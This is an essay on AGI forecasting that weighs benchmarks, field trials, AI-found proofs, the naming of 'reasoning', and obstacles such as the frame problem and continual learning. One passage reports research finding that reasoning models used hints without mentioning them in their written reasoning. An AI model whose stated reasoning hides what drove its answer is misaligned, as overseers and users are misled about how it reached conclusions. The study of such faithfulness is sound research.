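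Dreyfus also examined some of the celebrated results. A geometry program by Herbert Gelernter had found a proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and a reviewer wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed it. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, around AD 300. Newell, Shaw and Simon's first theorem prover had proved 38 of 52 theorems using rules of thumb meant to resemble human thinking. A program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 in under five minutes without such rules, so the theorems were evidently simple enough for a machine to prove without imitating human thinking. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon had written that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs was needed to fulfill their predictions, but two years later their chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

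Dreyfus did worse when he tried to say where the limit was. He argued that digital computers could handle rote association and simple formal problems, but not everyday activities such as translating in context or recognizing distorted patterns, and that they would have only slight success with chess and difficult mathematics. He thought further progress would need "computers of an entirely different sort". In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert made fun of Dreyfus's claim that a computer-controlled arm was unlikely to move fast enough to play ping-pong.

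Computers now translate, recognize faces, and beat everyone at chess. Dreyfus has a partial defense, because he was attacking programs that manipulated explicit symbols step by step. He quoted Shannon's hope for a machine that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which describes a neural network fairly well. He also noted that people eventually made gold from lead, but only after they had given up alchemy for nuclear physics. But neural networks run on digital chips, so the defense is only partial. He was right that the early successes were weak evidence but wrong about which tasks were out of reach, and a skeptic today could easily be right and wrong in the same ways.

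### The charge against benchmarks

Today's version of the objection rests on four features of a typical benchmark. Its tasks are well specified, so each question includes the information needed to answer it. A computer scores the answers, which rules out tasks it can't score. The questions, or close variants, may be in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Developers also optimize for the score because they use it to advertise their models.

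SHRDLU's world was also well specified, and anyone could see whether the blocks were stacked correctly. Contamination and optimization are newer worries. A program in 1970 could not have memorized test questions from the internet. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers have documented contamination in widely used benchmarks, and recommend questions that change every month and tests that outsiders keep under strict access control.

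Language models are more general than GPS was. Newell had to write new code before GPS could attempt a new subject, while a language model attempts algebra, contract law and bug fixing with the same weights, and nobody builds one for a single test. A system can therefore be general even if the benchmark used to test it is as narrow as the blocks world.

Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) applied the concept to AI in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, titled after a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The paper's main examples were ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tests. Researchers had come to treat scores on them as measures of progress in vision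 or language understanding as a whole. The paper argued that no finite collection could support such a claim, and that the contents of these collections depended a good deal on what was available. It criticized how people interpret scores but didn't measure how badly the scores misled them.

Four years later, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) published a larger review, *Measuring what Matters*, in which 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Almost half of the benchmarks that defined the ability they tested used a contested definition. About 27% relied on convenience samples, such as questions from existing tests and human exams. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. One of the paper's examples resembles the toy domains of the 1960s. Exams that forbid calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high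 score on them would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

That undermines many individual scores and any forecast that takes a label such as "reasoning" at face value. But a badly validated test may still measure something real. To find out, people have to test models on tasks with some or all of the four features removed.

### From colored grids to freelance projects

The ARC-AGI tests address memorization most directly. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed them around puzzles that are new to the test-taker. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The organizers keep the puzzles used for official scores private. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, although it had solved about half of the easier puzzles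 in the first version. At that point the skeptics had a strong case, since much of o3's ability on the first set of puzzles did not carry over to the second.

ARC-AGI-3 also removes the instructions. The player enters a small game and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score reflects how many actions the player needs compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%.

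| Test | Earlier result | Best results by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2), 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | No comparable result | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The November figures come from two of Mowshowitz's reviews of new models. The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two results on the same games comes from the software around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model's predecessor, reported a score of 99.9%. According to the software company MindStudio, that run used an adapter, and OpenAI's chart compared the result with those of older models tested under less favorable conditions. Preserving a model's reasoning between steps is arguably fair, since a shipped product may do the same,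 but it makes the comparison unreliable. MindStudio also reports the ARC Prize team's caution that a perfect score is a step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence.

That caution seems right. Memorization is a poor explanation for results on ARC-AGI-3, and its games are not well specified, because finding the goal is part of the task. But the games are still tiny worlds with fixed rules and automatic scores, closer in physical simplicity to SHRDLU's table than to an office. Developers also knew the test was coming.

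Other tests use ordinary software. On OSWorld 2.0, in which models operate a computer, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes a task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) goes further by using jobs that someone had already paid for. Its 240 projects were collected from freelancers and include product animations, architectural drawings, audio editing, small games and data analysis. Half of them had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was over $600. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

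The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were basic, such as corrupt files, videos that stopped far too early, and a house whose appearance changed from one drawing to the next. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The index is less open to the toy-domain criticism than the ARC-AGI tests are, because its problems come from clients and people judge the results. The projects are still simplified. They leave out work that requires talking with the client or belonging to a team, and they come with a written brief, which means that someone has already decided what they want. Developers now advertise their scores on the index too, so it will probably become a target like the other benchmarks. Even so, a sixteenfold rise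 in 13 months on animation and drafting is hard to explain as memorization. The system still fails on most of these projects, though, so it is hard to call it a general substitute for freelancers.

### Trials in people's own work

Anyone relying on benchmarks in early 2025 would have expected AI to make good programmers faster. METR tested this in a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The trial recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks that they needed to do anyway, each taking about two hours, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

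The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour on METR's own tasks, so a model that did well on a programming benchmark slowed experts down in their actual work.

A smaller METR experiment from August 2025 suggests part of the reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from large open-source projects on its own, and its code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them. When a person reviewed the passing solutions, none was ready to use. They lacked adequate tests or documentation, or did not meet the project's coding standards. Maintainers care about these things, but automatic tests don't measure most of them.

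METR repeated the trial from August 2025 with newer tools and published the results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*:

| Group | Developers | Effect of AI on time taken | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
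| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The newer estimates point to a speedup instead of a slowdown, but both of their intervals include no effect. METR thinks the follow-up understates the speedup, partly because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the tasks on which AI helped most were the most likely to be left out.

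So the original result is good evidence that benchmark scores overstated the usefulness of AI in early 2025, but people shouldn't cite it as a description of AI in late 2026. It also measured how much a tool helps an expert, and a system that doesn't help an expert in a hurry can still do a novice's job. Its most lasting finding may be that the developers were wrong, even after finishing the work, about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. This is a reason to distrust testimonials about AI, including those from AI companies' own staff.

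Epoch AI ran the most realistic of these tests in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

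The two leading models roughly tie on the benchmark-based Epoch Capabilities Index, but they were 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own work. The index did not reflect a large difference that an employer would care about, which is direct evidence for the skeptics' charge.

But a toy-domain program would not score 82% outside its domain. SHRDLU could not have started on Epoch AI's tasks, or on any task that wasn't about its blocks. These models did most of what was required on tasks taken from an organization's actual work, but fell short of what a demanding employer would accept. Epoch AI is one small research organization with high standards, and its tasks are harder and more open-ended than a good deal of paid work. The result is strong evidence that AGI had not arrived by November 2026, but much weaker evidence that it won't arrive soon.

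### Problems nobody had solved

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. In the second half of 2026, AI systems also settled questions that nobody had been able to answer, which addresses a skeptic's objection that the people who wrote the FrontierMath questions already knew the answers.

On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, governs how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. The proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for a family of related functions. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized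 Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) confirmed both results and a later, 76,000-line version of the proof.

In September, OpenAI also published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Live Science* reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, though the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved, with heavy help from AI, that this can happen without an outside force. In October, OpenAI solved half of another famous problem by proving that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

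Contamination can't explain these results, since there was no answer to memorize. Nobody had simplified the problems to suit a machine, either. Mathematicians had posed them for their own reasons and worked on them for decades, in Riemann's case for 167 years. When Dreyfus responded in 1965 to Simon's prediction of an important new theorem, he could point out that the best result so far was a proof from antiquity. Critics can't make that reply now, even if Simon was off by half a century.

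The best reply to all this is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. Because a computer can verify a formal proof, developers can train a model on its own successful attempts and let thousands of agents search with no person reading the drafts. The Navier–Stokes effort took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of nonstop work by one agent. Nobody could run a search like that for a good sick-leave policy, because a person would have to judge every draft. Proofs are also exactly the kind of problem GPS worked on. Newell, Shaw and Simon described proving a theorem as turning axioms into the desired result by permitted steps. Of the four features in the charge against benchmarks, open mathematical problems lack contamination, but they are as well specified and as easy to score as any known task.

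This reply is correct, but it explains less than it seems to. Proofs were just as checkable in 1959, yet for most of the time since, programs produced very little that mathematicians wanted. A checker can reject bad proofs but doesn't supply good ones, and any search for good ones faces the combinatorial explosion. The change came when programs became able to find promising steps among the possibilities. Dreyfus had named difficult mathematics as a field where this takes intuition as well as calculation.

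People also still did some of the work that a computer can't check. Riemann posed the question, and Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A committee of five experts accepted the Yang–Mills proof in November, but *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) said that the proof had not properly credited the human work it rests on. The results show that AI can do original work at the highest level when the goal is exact. They offer much less evidence about work that includes deciding what the goal should be, which is where Epoch AI found the models weakest.

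### Toy domains and narrow ones

Mathematics and the blocks world are both narrow, so narrowness alone doesn't make a domain a toy. A better test is to restore what the designers left out and see whether the methods still work. SHRDLU's way of resolving ambiguous sentences would have failed this test, because it depended on a complete and correct database. Nothing was left out of the Riemann hypothesis. The machine faced the same problem that mathematicians had failed to solve, and they can use the result whether or not they care about AI. Championship chess also passes, but the ARC-AGI games don't and were never meant to. Exam questions fall in between, depending on how closely the exam resembles the job.

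Dreyfus's objection still applies to real tasks, because a system can do very well at one without being close to AGI. Deep Blue beat the world champion at the full game of chess but could do nothing else. To judge how much a narrow success means for AGI, a forecaster has to check whether the same system also improves at tasks its developers weren't aiming at. GPS and SHRDLU showed no such improvement, because each new subject needed new programming. Today's models do seem to transfer some of their ability to other tasks, as the rising share of freelance projects they complete acceptably suggests. But two models with nearly equal benchmark results can differ by 17 points on an employer's own tasks, so an AGI date based on benchmark scores alone should have a wide margin of error.

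## Do words such as "reasoning" mislead forecasters as "understanding" once did?

A benchmark score can be accurate and still mislead a forecaster if the test's name suggests a broader ability than the test measures. Early AI researchers had the same problem with the names they gave their programs, and in 1976 one of them proposed a simple check. The check is still useful now that companies sell "reasoning models" and describe what the models write as "thinking". One common argument for short timelines fails it, but forecasts based on measured tasks mostly pass.

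### UNDERSTAND and G0034

The names programmers give the parts of a program remind people what each part is for, but don't affect how the program runs. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained that AI researchers named parts of their programs after the human abilities they hoped to reproduce, and he called such names wishful mnemonics. He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself".

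McDermott's remedy was to rename the loop G0034 and see whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding. The essay *Truly Part of You* quotes another of his examples. Some programs stored knowledge as a network of labeled links, such as HAPPINESS "is a" STATE-OF-MIND. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program has recorded only that HAPPINESS is a G1073, which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious". Even the label "is a" could be wishful, and McDermott spent three pages on it, according to a summary by Ireson-Paine.

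Simon's 1957 chess prediction passes this check because anyone can see whether G0034 has won the championship. His statement that there were now machines that think, learn and create fails it. With symbols in place of those verbs, his audience would have had only a few narrow programs to go on, and these gave little reason to expect machines to match the range of the human mind. The verbs made this seem more likely, since a person who can think and learn can usually take up a new subject. The word "General" in "General Problem Solver" encouraged the same inference.

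Still, nobody has shown that the vocabulary caused the forecasts. Simon and Newell may have been convinced by what their programs could do and chosen the verbs afterward.

### Tests named after reading

Mitchell extended McDermott's complaint from the names of programs to the names of tests. When she wrote in 2021, the most widely cited language benchmarks included GLUE, whose full name is General Language Understanding Evaluation, and two reading tests, the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. The best programs already outscored people on all three, though the people were typically workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. One headline said that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

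Mitchell replied that the benchmarks tested only very limited versions of these abilities. Many also allowed shortcuts, meaning statistical patterns that let a program find the right answer without the skill being tested. For example, if the correct choice in a multiple-choice reading test tends to be the longest, a program can score well without using the passage.

Mitchell objected to the word "learning" too, because a person who has learned something can use it in new contexts and machine-learning systems often could not. The DeepMind researcher who said that the Go program AlphaGo "thought it would win" presumably didn't mean it literally, but Mitchell argued that such shorthand can unconsciously shape how even experts judge a system's closeness to human intelligence. That is plausible, but she didn't measure the effect. Her clearest examples come from headlines and company publicity,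 and they don't show that the words changed anyone's forecast.

### The text before the answer

The current dispute is about what a reasoning model writes before its answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek has described how it trained its model R1. The model attempted problems, an automatic checker scored its answers, and training made texts that ended in correct answers more likely. The checker did not assess whether the steps in between were sound. DeepSeek's researchers nonetheless drew attention to an "aha" in one of these texts, as if the model had suddenly realized something.

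Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urged researchers to stop calling the text that models write before answering "reasoning" or "thinking". They cited McDermott and called the habit wishful and a source of false confidence. They accepted that models often answer better when they write this text first, but doubted that it leads to the answer by logical steps that a reader could follow.

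That is hard to check in a large model, which may produce pages of rambling English for a small problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained small models of about 380 million weights from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The intermediate text in the training data came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of the distance traveled so far and the estimated distance remaining, and it can print a record of every step. A program can replay this record and reject it at the first illegal step.

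One group of models trained on 500,000 mazes with the correct A* records. For another group, the researchers shuffled the records, so that each maze came with the record of an unrelated maze but the correct path. These are the results on new mazes of the same type:

| What the model saw in training | Mazes solved | Solved mazes with a valid record | Mazes solved after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
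| Paths only | 10.0% | No record | Not given |
| Paths and correct records | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% |
| Paths and shuffled records | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% |

The model that wrote irrelevant records did slightly better than the one that wrote proper ones, and both did far better than the model that wrote none. The gap between the first two was large on some unfamiliar mazes. Among models trained on a second, more cave-like kind of maze, the one with shuffled records solved 95.4% of a new type, while the one with correct records solved 62.1%. Reinforcement learning, in which the models practiced and were rewarded for correct paths, raised the success of the model with correct records from 56.2% to 89.1% on the kind of maze it was trained on. The share of its solutions with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4% during this training.

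The length of the text was also a poor sign of effort. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a model trained on complex mazes that often wrote extremely long records for a grid with no walls between start and goal, in many cases until it reached its length limit. They also argue that the mathematics of R1's training method rewards longer text, so the growing length that DeepSeek presented as a sign of learning to reason may not be one.

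These experiments show that intermediate text can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean, but they don't show that the large models work this way. In the first experiment, 97.7% of correct paths came with a flawless record, which is a close connection, although it weakened as the mazes got harder. A small network may also be able to find a path without using the record, whereas a model working on a long proof may have to write down intermediate results to build on them. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely consistent results when they adapted a pretrained model with eight billion weights, but they also tested it on mazes.

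Researchers can test larger models by adding a hint to a question. If the answer changes to match the hint, but the text the model writes before answering never mentions it, that text has left out something that determined the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests in 2025 and found that reasoning models often used a hint without mentioning it. The text is therefore an unreliable account of where an answer came from, even when the answer is right.

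Kambhampati and colleagues report that showing users a model's intermediate text, or a summary of it, made them more likely to accept wrong answers than showing them the answer alone. This may be the most relevant experiment for forecasters, because someone who shortens a forecast after reading an impressive transcript could be making the same mistake.

### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many people took as proof that reasoning models don't reason. The researchers used four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers trade places. In River Crossing, which is related to the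 missionaries and cannibals puzzle, the player takes actors and their agents across a river, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The tests covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without intermediate text, and OpenAI's o3-mini. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Past a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero, which the paper called a "complete accuracy collapse". Near that size the reasoning models also began to write less, though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

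With *n* disks, the Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, and one illegal move fails the whole attempt. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of a perfect solution is then

P(success) = *p*^(2^*n* − 1)

If the model gets each move right 99% of the time, it solves the puzzle with five disks 73% of the time, with seven disks 28%, with eight disks 8% and with ten disks almost never. A constant error rate can therefore produce a steep drop in accuracy without any change in how the model works, so a steep drop isn't by itself a sign that reasoning has broken down. A constant error rate doesn't explain all the data, though, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten.

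### Output limits and impossible crossings

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Lawsen later said he had intended it as a joke, and according to The Decoder it contained many mistakes. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus called it "error-ridden" and defended Apple's result. Some of the reply's points still deserve an answer.

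One objection was that the models ran out of tokens. Lawsen estimated ten tokens per move, so 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed. Apple's researchers replied in a revised version of their paper that accuracy had already collapsed at eight disks, which need only about 2,600 tokens. They added that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. They also dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

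*Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a more careful reply from the same month, better explains the shrinking text. When its author repeated the test with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that listing every move would take too many tokens. It gave the correct algorithm, then produced a wrong list of moves without working through them. Apple's scoring correctly counted this as a failure to solve the puzzle, but the failure doesn't show that the model lacked the method. Lawsen also asked several models for a program to print the 15-disk solution, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

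River Crossing had a worse problem, because Apple had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution. The revised paper removed these cases and pointed out that models had already failed at three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated both disputed tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes about 200 moves. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. On the Tower of Hanoi, it still failed at around eight disks, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques et al., 2025) let a model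 see the new position after each move before choosing the next, but its performance still collapsed.

So the models of 2025 were bad at carrying out a long, simple procedure by hand, though the River Crossing result reflected the test at least as much as the models. Researchers still disagree about how much the models' weakness matters. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* points out that a sensible person would also write a program instead of listing 1,023 moves. Apple's researchers answer that a program shows nothing about understanding when the solution is already well known, and they ask how a model that can't reliably take one step after another could write complex code.

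### What happened after the "collapse"

Their question about code was fair, and later results largely answer it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in Apple's tests, had a time horizon of one hour on METR's tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later. Horizons could not have grown this way if small errors had kept accumulating as they did in the Tower of Hanoi, so newer models must make fewer errors or correct more of them.

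Progress in mathematics was even faster. Soon after Apple's paper, reasoning models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in a single attempt in May 2026. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, came in November. These results show that failing to write out 255 moves without a slip did not prevent models from solving far harder problems, though they don't show that models can now write out those moves.

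The question in Quanta Magazine's title remains open. It matters to forecasters because a model that gets right answers by relying on shortcuts may fail when the task changes. Forecasters can check for this by testing models on new tasks, without first settling whether the models reason.

A forecaster who rejected the word "reasoning" in 2025 and concluded that models only imitated its form would have made poor forecasts. The word's comparison with people suggested that models trained to work through problems in steps might go on to solve new ones, and in mathematics they did. Unflattering words need McDermott's check as much as flattering ones. Stated without the words "illusion" and "collapse", Apple's main finding is that several models scored near zero when they had to list every move of certain puzzles above a certain size. This finding is true but gives little support to the paper's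 suggestion of "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### Two claims without their words

A popular argument for short timelines is that science and management depend on reasoning, that models can now reason, and that they will therefore soon do both jobs. If the meaningless label G0034 replaces "reason" in the claim about models, it can stand only for what people have observed, which is that models write a long text before answering and often answer better as a result. The conclusion then no longer follows, because science and management depend on reasoning and models are only known to G0034. To repair the argument, a forecaster would have to show that G0034 does for a laboratory or a company what reasoning does. That would take results from laboratories and companies, which would support the forecast without the word "reasoning".

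The claim that "the model finishes eight-hour software tasks half the time" holds up much better when we call the model G0001, because the measurement doesn't depend on whether G0001 thinks. On a set of tasks that take skilled people about eight hours, G0001 produces work that passes the scoring half the time. An employer would still be interested in that result, and a forecaster could still compare the figure with last year's and extend the trend.

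The claim does lose some meaning if a symbol also replaces "software tasks", because that phrase suggests the work of a software developer, most of which is less tidy than METR's tasks. "Finishes" can be a wishful word too, since code that passes automatic tests isn't always ready to use. The claim still holds for METR's tasks, but a forecaster who wants to apply it to whole jobs needs separate evidence.

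The same check works on the milestones that forecasters predict. The AI Futures Project defines "Superhuman AI Researcher" by a choice that a company would make, so people could recognize the milestone under any name, even though this one sounds like a wishful mnemonic. AGI also passes if it means equaling people at most economically valuable work, but not if it means only a machine that truly understands, because nobody could say when that forecast had come true.

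## What could be the unforeseen obstacle this time?

A forecaster can define AGI precisely, measure progress on real tasks and still be far off, because an obstacle nobody has noticed may remain. Forecasters in the 1960s missed obstacles such as the frame problem, which John McCarthy and the computer scientist Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Nine years earlier, Simon had predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

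### The telephone that stays put

McCarthy wanted programs to store their knowledge as statements in logic and to choose actions by proving that those actions would reach a goal. In their 1969 paper, he and Hayes set out to prove that a person with a telephone could talk to someone by looking up the number in the phone book and dialing it. They could not complete the proof until they added an assumption no human would think to mention, that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

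A program that reasons by logic can conclude only what follows from the statements it is given, so it can't conclude that a fact is still true after an action unless it has a statement that the action doesn't change that fact. With *n* actions and *m* facts, a programmer may need to write as many as *m* × *n* of these statements. Five actions and eight facts require at most 40, which a person could write in an afternoon, but a thousand actions and 10,000 facts could require ten million.

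The statements may not even be true, since picking up the phone book may drag the phone off the table if the phone's cord runs under the book. To allow for such cases, a program would have to identify which of its many facts matter to an action without checking them all. Philosophers adopted the name "frame problem" for this broader difficulty of determining what is relevant.

No program that worked in 1960 could have revealed the problem. When GPS moved two missionaries across the river, it replaced one complete arrangement with another, so there were no other facts to keep track of. A logic proof doesn't involve a changing world. The difficulty arises only when a program reasons about actions using separate facts about an open-ended world. McCarthy had been arguing since 1958 that machines would need common sense, so the general area was known, but he had no large working program of this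 kind to learn from.

An obstacle is more likely to mislead forecasters if it hardly affects small programs. When a difficulty slows small programs down, it shows up in the early results, and anyone who extrapolates from those results automatically allows for it. The frame problem hardly slowed small programs but got worse as the program's world grew, so success on small problems gave no warning of it.

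### Common sense after language models

Logicians needed about two decades to deal with the narrow problem of stating what stays the same. The obvious repair was to assume that nothing changes unless stated otherwise. In the 1980s Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed how this could fail, using an example in which someone loads a gun, waits and then fires it at a person. The repaired logic allowed the conclusion that the gun became unloaded during the wait and the victim survived, because this involved no more unexplained change than the victim dying did. In 1991 Raymond Reiter described a better method, which gives each fact a single statement listing everything that can change it. Murray Shanahan called his 1997 book on the subject *Solving the Frame Problem*. But these solutions still required somebody to write down what people know about everyday life, which nobody ever managed to do.

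Language models mostly avoid the problem because they have no list of facts to update after each action. They learned to predict text written by people who took it for granted that telephones stay where they are, and the models' predictions reflect that assumption. In one test of common sense, a machine has to work out what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." By 2019, systems based on language models answered more than 90% of these questions correctly. In a later review, Vid Kocijan, Gary Marcus and others accepted that machines had beaten the test, but denied that they had acquired common sense.

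Some skeptics think the broader problem remains. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) argued that language models fail on problems that don't closely match anything in their training data. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against that as a general claim. But models still seem to have trouble judging relevance in long, open-ended work, since those Epoch AI tested in November struggled to pick out the findings that mattered. So the narrow frame problem is solved, and models have sidestepped most of the everyday kind, but the difficulty of judging relevance may remain part of several obstacles people now propose.

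### Learning on the job

A new employee may be of little use in the first week but very valuable after six months. Language models don't improve this way, because their weights normally stay fixed once training ends. A model can use notes from earlier sessions, but only as many as fit into the text it can process at one time. Developers could keep training it on its daily work, but training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

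Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers the gap fundamental. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent has to keep revising its approximations. Sutton thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. But he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The proposed cure builds on an algorithm that keeps a network able to learn by resetting a few of its least useful units throughout training. Sutton and Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn continually, so they have a commercial interest in saying that the problem is serious and that they can solve it.

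The best evidence that this obstacle is less serious than it sounds is that models' time horizons grew from minutes to many hours even though their weights stayed fixed while they worked. But no task in METR's original suite takes as long as learning a job. Someone could settle the question by giving a model the same job for six months and then comparing it with a fresh copy. The obstacle would be gone if the experienced copy outperformed the fresh one by as much as an experienced employee outperforms a new hire, without losing its other skills.

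### Why Patel no longer expects a long wait

Dwarkesh Patel had been one of the most prominent people making this argument. For about a year and a half, he maintained that models lacked basic learning abilities and that this limited their usefulness at work. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Then, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought it could plausibly come as early as 2027.

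He had changed his view of what AI has to be able to do first, but he had not concluded that models could now learn on the job. In a reply to critics eleven days later, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said that models were still worse than people at almost everything. He said that GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem but couldn't be his video editor.

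Patel reasons that models improve fastest where a computer can check the results, and that AI research offers plenty of such checks. For example, someone who tries a new training method can measure how well the resulting model predicts text it hasn't seen. He thinks models' strengths suit AI research better than mathematics, because mathematicians want new concepts more than long lists of settled conjectures, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a method works. Persistent trial and error and combining known ideas from neighboring fields could therefore advance AI research considerably. As an example, he cites the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It was published in 2017, but his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented it two years earlier.

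Patel expects that once models match the best human AI researchers, they will make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. The resulting systems would be generally capable in the way people are, and continual learning would be another research problem for them to solve.

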